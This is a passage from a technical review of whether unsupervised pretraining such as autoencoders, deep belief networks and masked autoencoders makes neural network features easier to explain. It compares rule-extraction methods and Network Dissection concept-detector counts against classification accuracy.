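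Their table supports a narrower conclusion. With the three-layer classifier and frozen features, lower reconstruction error went with higher accuracy on all six data sets. The correlations ran from −0.38 to −0.78, with error measured as Euclidean distance, and four of the six were statistically significant. With the linear classifier, they ran from −0.08 to 0.67, and the only significant one was a weak 0.13. One reading is that a good autoencoder retains information about the class, but often in a form that a linear layer can't use. The softmax layer in the MNIST experiment is a linear classifier, so the same problem would apply to it.

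Alberti and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders on the labels, froze them again and trained new decoders to see what the features still contained. The reconstructions became much worse on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers photographed in the street), but only slightly worse on MNIST. The MNIST result fits the finding that reconstruction and classification need largely the same features when images have no background. On a manuscript page, the fine-tuned network no longer reproduced the stains on the parchment, which are useless for telling text from background.

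### When pretraining raises accuracy

Even if reconstruction picks the wrong features, pretraining can improve accuracy. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* using fully connected networks on MNIST, with up to 400 random starts for each set-up. They pretrained with denoising autoencoders and then fine-tuned every layer. Pretraining lowered the average test error from 1.81% to 1.41% with one hidden layer and from 1.77% to 1.37% with two. Differences between random starts were around 0.1 points, so luck can't explain the improvement.

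One experiment tested whether pretraining helps merely by giving the weights a better starting size. It used random starting weights drawn from the same distribution as the pretrained ones. The errors were 1.94% and 1.69%, so size explains little of the benefit. With a top layer of only 20 units, pretrained networks had a higher error on the training images but a lower one on the test images than networks without pretraining. This fits the view of Larochelle and colleagues that pretraining restricts where fine-tuning can end up.

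Erhan and colleagues varied the layers from 25 to 800 units and found that pretraining helped networks with large layers but hurt those with small ones. They suggest that, as in the variance example, only a few of the main variations in the images may matter for the label, and a small layer is less likely to include them. The digit network has only eight units in its second convolutional layer, but each produces a whole map rather than one number, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.

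The number of labels matters as well. Paine and colleagues gave their convolutional autoencoder all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 without labels, then fine-tuned it on different numbers of labelled ones. In the following results, they also shifted the labelled images slightly at random to get more variety:

| Labelled images per class | Unlabelled to labelled | End-to-end | Pretrained and fine-tuned |
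|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 to 1 | 47.0% | 55.5% |
| 500 | 10 to 1 | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| 1,000 | 5 to 1 | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| 5,000 | 1 to 1 | 82.7% | 83.6% |

Without the shifts, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.09 points at 50 to 1 and lowered it by 0.67 points at 1 to 1. It is therefore unclear whether pretraining helps or hurts when every image has a label, but the effect is small either way. Every MNIST image has a label, so the comparison by Odense and d'Avila Garcez belongs in the last row. Pretraining would have added little accuracy there, even with fine-tuning.

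Dong, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations Using Convolutional Auto-encoders with Symmetric Skip Connections*, found a way to get more out of it. A skip connection carries the output of an encoder layer directly to the matching decoder layer. The decoder can then take fine detail from the early layers, and the top of the encoder doesn't have to store it. They trained the whole autoencoder jointly on damaged images and then fine-tuned the encoder:

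| Data set | No pretraining | Pretrained without skips | Pretrained with skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 93.95% | 92.07% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-100, all labels | 74.11% | 70.21% | 75.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 70.89% | 74.07% | 80.22% |
| STL-10, 1,000 labels | 64.6% | 70.2% | 75.8% |

With all the labels, pretraining with an ordinary autoencoder made the final classifier worse, even after fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a 30-layer autoencoder without skips. Their test of frozen features suggests another reason. In the autoencoder with skips, deeper layers were better for classification and worse for reconstruction, as in a network trained on labels. The autoencoder without skips did not show this pattern. They also report that, with other settings fixed, better reconstruction always led to higher accuracy after fine-tuning,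 which is the assumption that Alberti and colleagues set out to refute. Both findings can be true because the effect on accuracy depends on how the reconstruction is improved, and the skips improved the top-layer features as well as the reconstruction.

Classical layer-wise pretraining can greatly reduce accuracy. Xie and Thuerey tested it on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The pretrained network reached 20.8% accuracy, compared with 44.2% without pretraining and 54.7% with their own method, which uses reconstruction and labels together. The network was small, with about 12,000 weights, and the task was designed to be hard, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not be typical.

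### Frozen and fine-tuned features today

Masked autoencoders still show the gap. Balestriero and LeCun put their ImageNet accuracy at about 70% with frozen features and 84% after fine-tuning. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* cites a frozen-feature accuracy of 61.2% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, and 67.5% when pretraining included an extra penalty. In its own experiments, drawing new masks during training raised frozen-feature accuracy by more than 17 points, so these figures depend a good deal on how the patches are masked.

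A low score for frozen features can mean that the features lack class information or that the classifier on top is too simple to extract it. *Growing to See* (2026) therefore tests its masked autoencoders with a linear classifier on frozen features, with a two- or three-layer network on frozen features, and by fine-tuning the whole encoder.

*Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) gives an example of the second possibility. It scores a masked autoencoder trained on bird sounds by mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks the right species near the top. A small neural network that received the frozen features averaged over the recording scored about 15%. A classifier that compared the features at each position with 20 learned prototypes scored 50%, and full fine-tuning scored 55%. The frozen features already contained most of the information the classifier needed,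 but averaging removed it.

Fine-tuning also doesn't have to change the whole network. In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025), fine-tuning only one block of layers in a masked autoencoder came within 2% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

All of these models are vision transformers or derived from them, and they are much larger than the digit network. Their results make it likely that the MNIST autoencoder's frozen features lower accuracy somewhat, but we can't estimate from them by how much.

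### Does the complexity move to the last layer?

Ideally, a network would have hidden features with short rules, a classifier that is usually right, and a short rule for the classifier's decision. It is easy to get two of the three. If every hidden unit copied one pixel, each unit's rule would have a single literal, but the classifier would have to use a great many pixels to recognise a 7 reliably. A decision based on only three of those pixels would have a short rule but would often be wrong. A network trained end-to-end can have a unit that is active for nearly every 7 and hardly anything else, which makes the decision accurate and its rule short, but the unit itself is then hard to explain.

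This suggests an untested explanation for why the MNIST autoencoder's hidden units had fairly short rules while its softmax layer had no accurate ones. Reconstruction doesn't require a unit to specialise in one digit, so each unit may carry only a little information about the class. The softmax layer would then have to combine many units, so the complexity would be in the decision rather than in the features.

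The effect could be large. Suppose two classes are equally common and each literal matches the correct class 90% of the time, with independent errors. A 2-of-3 rule is then right 97% of the time. If each literal matches only 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 90 literals to be as accurate, which raises the complexity score of a softmax unit with 128 inputs from 0.02 to 0.70.

Spreading information thinly across many units would make the rules longer, but would not by itself make them less accurate. The loss of accuracy might come from turning activations into true-or-false statements. Suppose a softmax unit adds up a large number of independent units with equal weights, each unit follows a bell curve, and the sum is above the threshold for one image in ten. The number of units above their median has a correlation of only $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with the real sum. Even a rule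 that listed every unit would be wrong on about 8% of the images, hardly better than the 10% error from always predicting that the sum is below the threshold. A few units that almost always take one of two values would lose much less information in the conversion, and training on labels may encourage such units.

To test whether the information is thinly spread, one could retrain the softmax layer on only the best $k$ of the 128 units and plot classification accuracy against $k$ for all three networks. If it is thinly spread, the autoencoder's curve should rise much more slowly than the others. The same plot would be useful for the principal components, because using them made the autoencoder's last layer more explainable in Odense's preliminary test. If accuracy rose quickly as components were added but slowly as units were added, that would support Odense's result and count against thin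 spreading.

One could test the effect of the conversion by fitting a linear layer to the true-or-false literals, with a separate weight for each. If this layer agrees with the network on nearly every image, the conversion is harmless and the problem is the M-of-N form or the search. If the layer also fails to match the network, the thresholds have destroyed information needed for the decision.

Another possible explanation is that the autoencoder's classifier was less accurate. It may then have been undecided about many images, and any approximate rule will often disagree with a network that is close to undecided. Reporting the classification accuracy, and the rule error separately for confident and unconfident predictions, would show whether this happened.

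### Would fine-tuning undo the gain?

Fine-tuning could make the 128 units more specialised, which might raise the accuracy and shorten the rules for the softmax layer. But it also risks making the hidden units as hard to explain as those of a network trained on labels from the start.

Erhan and colleagues found some reassuring evidence when they compared the features of a pretrained network before and after 7.5 million updates of fine-tuning on digits. The first-layer weights looked almost the same and kept their signs, though units in the third layer changed more. For the upper layers, they searched for the input that activated each unit most. In the pretrained network, these inputs looked like parts of digits in the second layer and whole digits in the third, whereas in the network without pretraining they were harder to interpret. The network in their main example was pretrained with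 restricted Boltzmann machines, but they report similar results for denoising autoencoders.

They judged this by eye, and a picture of the input that most activates a unit doesn't show whether a short rule predicts the unit. The unchanged signs are more relevant to rules because they mean no literal switches to its negation. But small changes in the weights can still reorder the literals, and the thresholds can change.

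In the MNIST experiment, the autoencoder's advantage in explainability was clearest in the fully connected layer. Fine-tuning tends to change the upper layers most, so it may remove the gain where it was largest and preserve it in the first layer, where units are easiest to explain anyway.

A compromise would be to freeze the two convolutional layers and fine-tune only the 128 fully connected units and the softmax layer. The convolutional units' activations would stay the same, and the result from *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* suggests that adjusting a small part of a network can recover most of the accuracy. Measuring the rules and the classification accuracy every few hundred updates would show how much explainability the fully connected layer loses for each point of accuracy it gains. It would also show whether short rules for the softmax layer appear before the short rules for the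 hidden units disappear.

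## Do rules extracted from other pretrained networks point the same way?

Researchers have extracted rules from several other networks that first learned features without labels. These results neither confirm nor contradict the MNIST comparison, because none of the experiments also trained the same network end-to-end. The closest experiment compared a pretrained deep network with groups of shallower networks that learned only from labels, and the pretrained network's rules were no simpler.

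### Rules fitted to a unit's weights

A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, joined by weights that work in both directions. It learns to assign high probability to the data it receives, and its hidden units then supply the data for the next machine. In *Deep Logic Networks*, Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018) extracted rules from these networks without fine-tuning them, because they thought fine-tuning could break the modular structure that layer-wise training produces.

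They used *confidence rules*, such as

$$1.5 : h \leftrightarrow x_1 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge x_3.$$

This rule means that unit $h$ is active exactly when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are on and $x_2$ is off, and that the rule has a confidence of 1.5. The confidence is not a probability. It comes from the unit's weights $w_i$, which the method approximates by minimising

$$\sum_i (w_i - c\,s_i)^2.$$

Here $c$ is the confidence, and $s_i$ is 1 if input $i$ appears in the rule, −1 if its negation appears, and 0 if the rule leaves it out. For a given set of inputs, the best $c$ is the average size of their weights. For a given $c$, the best rule leaves out every input whose weight is smaller in size than $c/2$. The method starts with all inputs and alternates between these two steps until nothing changes.

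Odense gives an example with the weights 2, −1 and −0.5. Their average size is 1.17, so the method drops the third input, whose weight is smaller than half of that (0.58) in size. The other two weights have an average size of 1.5, and both are larger than half of that (0.75) in size, so the method stops with the rule $1.5 : h \leftrightarrow x_1 \wedge \neg x_2$.

The method drops few inputs when a unit has many weights of all sizes. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, it keeps about 54% of them, so a unit with 784 input pixels would get a rule with over 400 conditions. Real units may have many weights near zero, especially for pixels at the edge of the image, so their rules could be shorter, but the method doesn't ensure that they are short enough to read.

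Tran and d'Avila Garcez also don't use the rules as plain logic. To find the value of $h$, they add up the values of the inputs that should be on, subtract those of the inputs that should be off, and multiply the result by $c$. This is the unit's weighted sum with every weight rounded to $-c$, 0 or $c$.

The rounding does little damage in a single layer. Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained a machine with 500 hidden units on MNIST and gave its features to a separate classifier, which reached 98.55% accuracy. When they used values computed from the rules instead, the classifier reached 98.53%. The results were similarly close on handwritten letters and photographs of faces. They present the rules as a way to save memory, because each condition takes far less memory than a weight. That is fair, but saving memory doesn't necessarily make the rules a readable explanation.

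The errors add up in a deeper network. The researchers trained 155 deep belief networks on MNIST, each with layers of 500 and 1,000 hidden units, and replaced every layer with rules. The rules' accuracy was lower than the networks' by 15.3% on average. The gap shrank to 9.3% when they checked the rules' accuracy after every pass through the training data and lowered the learning rate whenever it dropped. So the networks became easier to describe with rules when training took the rules into account, though the learning without labels was the same.

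For the last layer, Tran and d'Avila Garcez wrote a separate rule for each pair of a hidden unit and a digit. With 1,000 units and ten digits, that makes 10,000 rules, each with one condition and its own confidence, which is just the table of weights in another notation. Using a single rule per digit lost more information. Similarly, the softmax layer of the MNIST autoencoder had no accurate rules. However, Tran and d'Avila Garcez had no network trained end-to-end, so a large layer trained on labels might have done just as badly under their method.

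Tran and d'Avila Garcez do mention results for label-trained networks on a much smaller problem, recognising promoters in DNA. Their own network had three hidden units, and one of its rules predicts a promoter when the first and third are active. Rules like this were right on 90% of the test examples on average, while an older M-of-N method had reached 92.5% on networks trained with labels. They warn that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Each network was also tested on only ten examples, so a single example changes its result by ten points. Their network had the labels among its visible units during training, so it didn't learn its features from the DNA alone.

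### When a rule has to be simply true or false

Odense tested how well confidence rules work as ordinary logical rules, where $h$ counts as active only if every condition holds. He proved that a rule used this way can have arbitrarily high confidence and still be almost always wrong.

If a unit has ten on-or-off inputs, a large positive weight $a$ for each, and no bias, the method returns a rule that requires all ten inputs to be on, with confidence $a$. But the unit is almost certain to be active when at least one input is on, so the rule is wrong for 1,022 of the 1,024 possible input combinations.

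Odense also shows why no better formula for the confidence would fix this. The rule error depends on how often each combination of inputs occurs, and a method that looks only at a unit's weights can't take that into account. We therefore can't compare two layers by the average confidence of their rules.

His remedy is to keep the conditions but require only M of them. Let $I_{\min}$ be the lowest input the unit could receive, which is its bias plus all its negative weights. The method chooses the smallest M for which

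$$M \cdot c + I_{\min} \geq 0,$$

so that M true conditions should be enough to make the unit more likely on than off. If no M is large enough, it adds the input with the next-largest weight and tries again. For the unit with ten equal weights, this gives a rule that is right on every input except possibly the one where everything is off.

The improvement is smaller for the unit with weights 2, −1 and −0.5. If it has no bias, $I_{\min}$ is −1.5 and the rule becomes "at least one of $x_1$ and not-$x_2$". Units in a Boltzmann machine switch on at random, with a probability that rises with their input, so even the best rule has some expected error. Over the eight possible inputs, the expected error is 37% for the original rule, 32% for the new one, and 28%, the lowest possible, for the rule "$x_1$ is on". The new method does not find this last rule because it gives both conditions a weight of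 1.5, although the weight for $x_2$ is only −1.

Odense compared the two methods on 12 small Boltzmann machines trained on the truth tables of logical functions. He also tested a slower search that builds a rule step by step, calculating the expected error each time. This search was generally the most accurate, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The M-of-N method was nearly as accurate, sometimes more so, and took only slightly longer than the original method. Odense considers it the best compromise between speed and accuracy. All 12 networks were trained as Boltzmann machines, so the tests compare extraction methods but not training methods.

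### Rules about pixels

Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, compared a pretrained network with networks that learned only from labels. A DIMLP, or "discretized interpretable multi-layer perceptron", is a fully connected network. Each unit in its first layer receives a single pixel, and the unit's activation rises in 50 steps instead of smoothly. The network's answer can therefore change only where some pixel crosses one of a fixed set of thresholds.

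The method finds the thresholds at which the network's answer changes, builds a decision tree from them, and then removes unnecessary conditions and rules. The final rules predict the digit directly from pixels, for example "if these three pixels are bright and those five are dark, the digit is a 5". By construction, the rules agree with the network on every training image.

For the deep version, Bologna and Hayashi trained a stack of autoencoders one after another and then retrained the whole network on the labels, so the rules describe fine-tuned features. The network that distinguished 5s from 8s had four hidden layers, with 784, 200, 100 and 30 units.

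They compared it with ensembles, which are groups of networks that decide together. Each network in an ensemble had two hidden layers, the second with only five units. In a bagged ensemble, each network learns from a different random sample of the images. In an arced ensemble, later networks see more of the images that earlier ones got wrong. These are the average results:

| | Bagged ensemble | Arced ensemble | Pretrained deep network |
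|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training images | 99.53% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy, test images | 98.61% | 98.99% | 99.54% |
| Number of rules | 262 | 886 | 879 |
| Conditions per rule | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Fidelity, test images | 98.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |

The deep network classified best, but its rules were no simpler than those of the arced ensemble, and it needed more than three times as many rules as the bagged ensemble. For 7% of the test images, either its rules predicted a different class from the network or no rule applied, compared with 2.2% for the bagged ensemble.

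The number of rules seems to depend on how closely a model fits its training images. The arced ensemble and the deep network fit practically all of them and needed almost 900 rules. The bagged ensemble made a few mistakes and needed far fewer. Pretraining isn't necessary to explain the difference, although the other differences between the models could be hiding an effect. Isolating that effect would require a comparison with the same four-layer network trained from random weights, which is missing.

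Bologna and Hayashi also trained less accurate models on only 1,000 images and stopped retraining the deep network after three passes, which should leave its features closer to their pretrained state than a hundred passes would. The accuracies were close this time, at 95.3% for the deep network and 94.6% for the bagged ensemble, but the deep network still had the longer explanation. It had 66 rules with 5.3 conditions each, while the ensemble had 47 with 4.7.

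The number of training images itself strongly affects how many rules are extracted. For a pretrained network trained to tell 0s from other digits, using 1,500 training images instead of about 12,000 reduced the rules from 832 to 54, while fidelity hardly changed (97.1% and 96.8%). Rule counts are therefore comparable only between networks that used the same number of images.

A larger pretrained network reached 98.63% accuracy on all ten digits, but extracting its rules would have taken too long. The rules that Bologna and Hayashi report for the whole of MNIST come instead from an ensemble of three small networks trained by arcing. The column headings in their table name the deep network by mistake, so a reader could easily mistake these results for evidence about pretraining. The ensemble yielded 65 rules with 11 conditions each and a fidelity of 99.1%, but no rule applied to 7,057 of the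 10,000 test images. Even so, the rules are far shorter than those Tran and d'Avila Garcez extracted from a deep belief network in 2013, which had 784 conditions each according to Bologna and Hayashi.

These rules describe decisions in terms of pixels and do not explain any hidden feature. They are readable mainly because of the special first layer, which the ensembles also have. Explaining the decision about one image takes only about eight conditions, but each rule from the pretrained network covers, on average, 62 of the 11,272 training images. Someone who wanted to know how the network recognises a 5 in general would have to read hundreds of rules.

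### Autoencoders with weights that can't be negative

One can also make an autoencoder more readable by restricting its weights. A common restriction is to penalise negative ones by adding

$$\lambda \sum_{w<0} w^2$$

to the reconstruction error, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the code is also non-negative, as it is with ReLU or sigmoid units, the decoder can only add patterns together. It can't use one pattern to erase part of another.

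Suppose an autoencoder has to reconstruct a 7, made of a bar and a diagonal stroke, and a 1, made of the diagonal stroke alone. Without the restriction, it could produce the 1 by using one unit to add a whole 7 and another to subtract the bar. The restriction prevents this subtraction, so the autoencoder needs separate units for the diagonal stroke and the bar, which are parts that a person would recognise.

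The restriction also removes much of the freedom to rotate the code. If one unit adds only the bar and another only the diagonal stroke, their patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the penalty discourages the negative weight.

A ban on negative weights still allows mixed patterns such as (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), which can reproduce any image in which neither part is more than five times as strong as the other. They fail only on images closer to a pure bar or a pure stroke. Like a sparsity penalty, the restriction should therefore work better for strokes than for properties like thickness, which every digit has.

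Non-negative weights can't reduce the lowest possible reconstruction error, and they often raise it. For example, suppose there are four images of 2×2 pixels, each with a different row or column lit. The two rows together light the same pixels as the two columns, so the bottom row equals both columns minus the top row. A linear autoencoder that can subtract therefore needs only three units to reconstruct all four images exactly, while one that can only add needs four. Those four units could respond to the rows and columns or to the individual pixels, and the restriction doesn't favour either.

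Restricting weights to be non-negative may also reduce classification accuracy. The unit that detects the left edge of a white stroke has a column of weights at −1. If these become 0, it gives the same output for an edge as for an all-white patch. Units need negative weights to detect that something is missing, and this seems to matter for digits, because Bologna and Hayashi found that conditions in the rules for a 5 often required pixels to be dark, such as those in the gaps that an 8 would close. If only the autoencoder has the restriction, the softmax layer can still use negative weights to count a bright pixel in such a gap against a 5. This may recover much of the accuracy, but it moves part of the explanation into the last layer.

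Non-negative weights would make a unit's M-of-N rule easier to read, because none of its conditions would be negated. The rule wouldn't necessarily have fewer conditions, though. A unit that adds up 100 pixels with equal positive weights looks tidy when its weights are plotted as an image, but it still needs a long rule.

Crediting pretraining with any of these benefits requires a further test, because one can add the same penalty to the error on the labelled task. Ngan and colleagues, for example, got shorter rules with a penalty of this sort applied during training on labels. Separating the effect of pretraining from that of the penalty requires comparing four networks: with and without pretraining, each with and without the penalty on the weights. If the penalty helps equally in both cases, there is little reason to pretrain for readable features. It might help the autoencoder more, because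 reconstruction otherwise puts few constraints on what a single unit does.

### What newer extraction methods would allow

DIMLP rules require a special first layer, and confidence rules are often unreliable as logic. A better comparison would use a method that works on networks as they are. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, describe one called ECLAIRE. It works in two steps:

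1. For each hidden layer, fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
2. For each of those rules, fit another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether the rule's conditions hold. Replace the conditions with the resulting rules about inputs.

Older methods of this kind replace one condition at a time and then multiply out all the combinations, so the number of rules can grow very large. ECLAIRE replaces all the conditions of a rule together. In a test where the right answer depended on only two of ten inputs, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules on average, with a fidelity of 91.4%. The older methods REM-D and DeepRED produced about 3,300 and 9,100 rules, with fidelities of around 88%.

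REM-D's rule count had a standard deviation of almost 6,300, nearly twice its mean. Shams and colleagues had earlier suggested that some random starting weights lead to more interpretable hidden layers than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues dispute this, because ECLAIRE's standard deviation in the same test was only 16. They think the variation comes from REM-D itself, since small differences between its decision trees multiply. This matters for pretraining because, if they are right, a single pair of networks could differ tenfold in rule count even though their features were equally easy to explain.

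They also found that giving ECLAIRE half as many training examples could cut the number of rules by about half while lowering fidelity by no more than half a percentage point. This fits Bologna and Hayashi's results and is another reason to be careful with rule counts.

ECLAIRE's first step would be the most useful for comparing the MNIST networks. Applied to the 128 fully connected units, it would show how many rules it takes to get from these units to the predicted digit. A decision tree can use several thresholds for the same unit, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez allow only one per input. If ECLAIRE found accurate rules for the autoencoder's last layer, the single threshold or the M-of-N form was probably the problem. If it also found none, that would be further evidence that the information about the digit is spread thinly over many units.

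The second step is less suitable because it describes everything in pixels, which hides the features. ECLAIRE also did badly with many classes. On a task with 26 letters, its fidelity was 55.7%, lower than the 60.3% from a method that ignores the hidden layers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that each rule applies to too few examples when there are so many classes. They tested only fully connected networks with at most 128 units per layer, and none of their tasks used raw images. It therefore makes sense to start with two digits, such as 5 and 8, and the digit network's upper layers.

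ERIC, which Ngan and colleagues applied to convolutional networks, could also extract rules from the last convolutional layer of both copies without retraining them. The method in *Bern2Edge* would require training new networks, because it depends on a special activation function. With any method, both copies should get the same images and the same range of settings.

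## Do pretrained networks contain more units that match human concepts?

Researchers have extracted rules from only a few pretrained networks, but they have tested many more for whether a person can recognise what a unit responds to. Networks trained with labels usually do better on this test than networks trained without them. Hardly any of the networks compared are plain autoencoders, so the result may not apply to the MNIST experiment.

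### Drawing a picture for each unit

Plotting a unit's weights as an image shows what it responds to only in the first layer. For higher layers, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation, which searches for the image $x$ that makes the unit's activation $h(x)$ as large as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} h(x).$$

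The search starts from random pixels. It calculates how the activation would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this until the activation stops growing. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but the search changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. After each step, the method rescales the pixel values to a fixed overall size $\rho$, since otherwise it could raise the activation by making every pixel more extreme. For a first-layer unit, the result is the unit's own pattern of weights.

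Erhan and colleagues tried this on a stack of denoising autoencoders and on a deep belief network, both trained without labels. For networks trained on digits, some of the pictures for third-layer units looked like rough digits. For an autoencoder trained on 12×12-pixel patches of photographs, some units in the upper layers responded to corners. Nine different random starts usually led to the same picture, and each picture mainly activated its own unit, so the pictures weren't artifacts of the search. But with 20×20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to the same picture. The researchers suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are simple images.

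They also found that the two networks had learned different features, although both were trained without labels. On photographs, the deep belief network's first-layer weights looked poor enough that one might have dismissed the whole network, but its second layer contained recognisable edges and gratings. They said little about networks trained on labels, except that the method also worked on them. Their 2010 study of pretraining compared a pretrained network with one trained only on labels and found the pretrained network's pictures easier to interpret, but they judged this only by eye.

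In the lowest layers, the two kinds of training may not differ much. Nguyen, Fookes and Sridharan (2015), in *Improving Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared the 96 first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on labels with 96 filters from a convolutional deep belief network trained without labels on other photographs. Both sets looked like edge and corner detectors. They then put the unsupervised filters into AlexNet, kept them fixed and trained the rest on labels. The share of images whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses went from 18.2% to 17.7% with one layer replaced, and was 18.1% with two and 18.9% with three. These are single figures with no measure of spread, so the small differences could be chance, but they suggest that the first two layers are nearly interchangeable. Differences in explainability are therefore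 more likely to appear in higher layers, where Schneider and Vlachos also found that reconstruction and classification diverge.

### Counting the units that match a concept

Someone still has to look at each picture and decide what it shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count, and Zhou and colleagues used an extended version of the method. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the steps are:

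1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of these positions.
3. Enlarge the activation maps to the size of the labelled images and mark the areas above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that the marked regions and the concept share by the total area that they cover together. This ratio is the overlap.
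5. If the highest overlap is above 0.04, call the unit a concept detector for that concept.

The layer's score is the number of different concepts that at least one of its units detects, called the number of "unique detectors". Ten units that all detect dogs add only one to the score.

An overlap of 0.04 is small. If the marked regions and the concept have the same total area, only about 8% of the marked area needs to lie on the concept. That is still 15 times the share expected by chance, because a concept of that size covers only 0.5% of the total image area. The best detectors for buses and aeroplanes in deeper networks have overlaps above 0.25. Zhou and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 limit changes the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

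The 0.5% threshold prevents any unit from qualifying as a detector for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels. Even if the unit's marked regions lie entirely on that colour, its score falls below the cutoff of 0.04, which is 0.005/0.125. Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold because looser ones match units with general concepts such as colours. Two of their units matched paintings and horses at 0.5%, but both matched "brown" at looser thresholds. A label therefore describes what a unit responds to when it is most active, which may differ from what it responds to when it is less active.

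Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described the image areas that activated each unit most. These are the average shares of "yes" votes for units that people had found interpretable:

| Units | Labels written by people | Labels from Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 82% | 37% |
| Last convolutional layer | 91% | 71% |
| Last layer, objects only | 90% | 75% |
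| Last layer, textures only | 96% | 39% |

The automatic labels are fairly good for object detectors in the last layer and poor for texture detectors. This matters when comparing training methods, because networks trained without labeled data have mostly texture detectors.

### Many textures and few objects

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 12 networks trained by self-supervised learning, which uses tasks made from the data itself instead of human labels. For example, one network had to put the shuffled pieces of an image back in order, and another had to predict the sound that went with a video frame. Eleven of the networks were AlexNets or close variants, and one was a deeper network called VGG. An AlexNet trained on labels for 365 kinds of scene had more unique detectors than any of the self-supervised networks, which had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

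Three of the tasks resemble an autoencoder's. In inpainting, the network fills in a missing part of the image, much as a masked autoencoder does. In colourisation, it predicts the colours of a greyscale image. In cross-channel prediction, one half of the network predicts colour from brightness and the other half predicts brightness from colour. All three networks produce image content, but each has to predict something missing from its input, so copying the input would not help.

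Of the three, Zhou and colleagues discuss only colourisation in detail. That network had mostly texture detectors and almost no colour detectors, which they take as a sign that units come to represent the concepts a task requires. This isn't very strong evidence, since the network only received grey images and could hardly have learned to detect colours whatever its task. The networks for sounds and shuffled pieces are more convincing examples. Both had some detectors for objects or parts, such as people's heads, which help in working out what is making a noise or where a piece goes. By the same reasoning, an autoencoder should mostly learn colours and textures, because they dominate the reconstruction error.

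A network may not need class labels to develop object detectors. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network from scratch to write captions, and many object detectors emerged. Their emergence may depend on whether the training target refers to objects at all.

The number of unique detectors exaggerates the difference, because Broden labels 584 kinds of object but only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. If each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer perfectly matched a texture, a material or a colour, the layer would have at most 90 unique detectors, whereas a layer of object detectors could have 256. The shortage of object detectors in self-supervised networks is therefore a more reliable finding than their lower total.

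The networks also learned from different images. Training on scenes produces more detectors than training on objects, so part of the scene network's lead could come from its images rather than its labels. Also, if any of the AlexNet variants used batch normalization, that alone would probably have lowered its detector count.

### A low count can mean two things

A network may have few concept detectors because it hasn't learned the concepts, or because it has spread them over several units. Spreading can greatly reduce the number of detectors. In the rotation experiment by Zhou and colleagues, random mixtures of the units matched 80% fewer concepts but were almost as useful for classification.

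They also rotated the units gradually, using a fractional power $Q^{\alpha}$ of the full rotation $Q$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ rose. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number fell in both, but it fell further in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

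All of these networks learned from labels. Rotating the representations of self-supervised networks would also be useful, especially an autoencoder's, because its reconstruction error may do little to keep concepts in separate units. If the number of detectors fell sharply, the original units must have been specially aligned with concepts. If it hardly changed, the original units matched concepts no better than random mixtures of them would, and the network might still contain many concepts that Network Dissection can't find but that methods looking at combinations of units could.

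Random mixtures are also a low standard for comparison. Each one blends all 256 units, so a unit that responds clearly to dogs contributes very little to any of them. The experiment shows that single units match concepts better than random mixtures do, but other mixtures could match concepts better than single units.

### What happens to concept detectors during fine-tuning

If pretraining without labels produces texture detectors, fine-tuning might turn some of them into object detectors. The evidence is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only between two labelled data sets, ImageNet's objects and the 365 scene categories. When they fine-tuned from objects to scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept, and 135 did in the other direction.

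The units that changed often switched to a concept that resembled their old one. For example, a detector for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows. Of the 117 units that changed in the switch from objects to scenes, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other 8 showed no clear connection.

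The number of object detectors also moved towards what the new task usually produces. It first fell and then rose when a network trained on objects learned scenes, and it slowly declined when a network trained on scenes learned objects. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve about half of the individual concepts while the layer comes to resemble one trained only on the new task. Classification accuracy was almost the same as after training from scratch.

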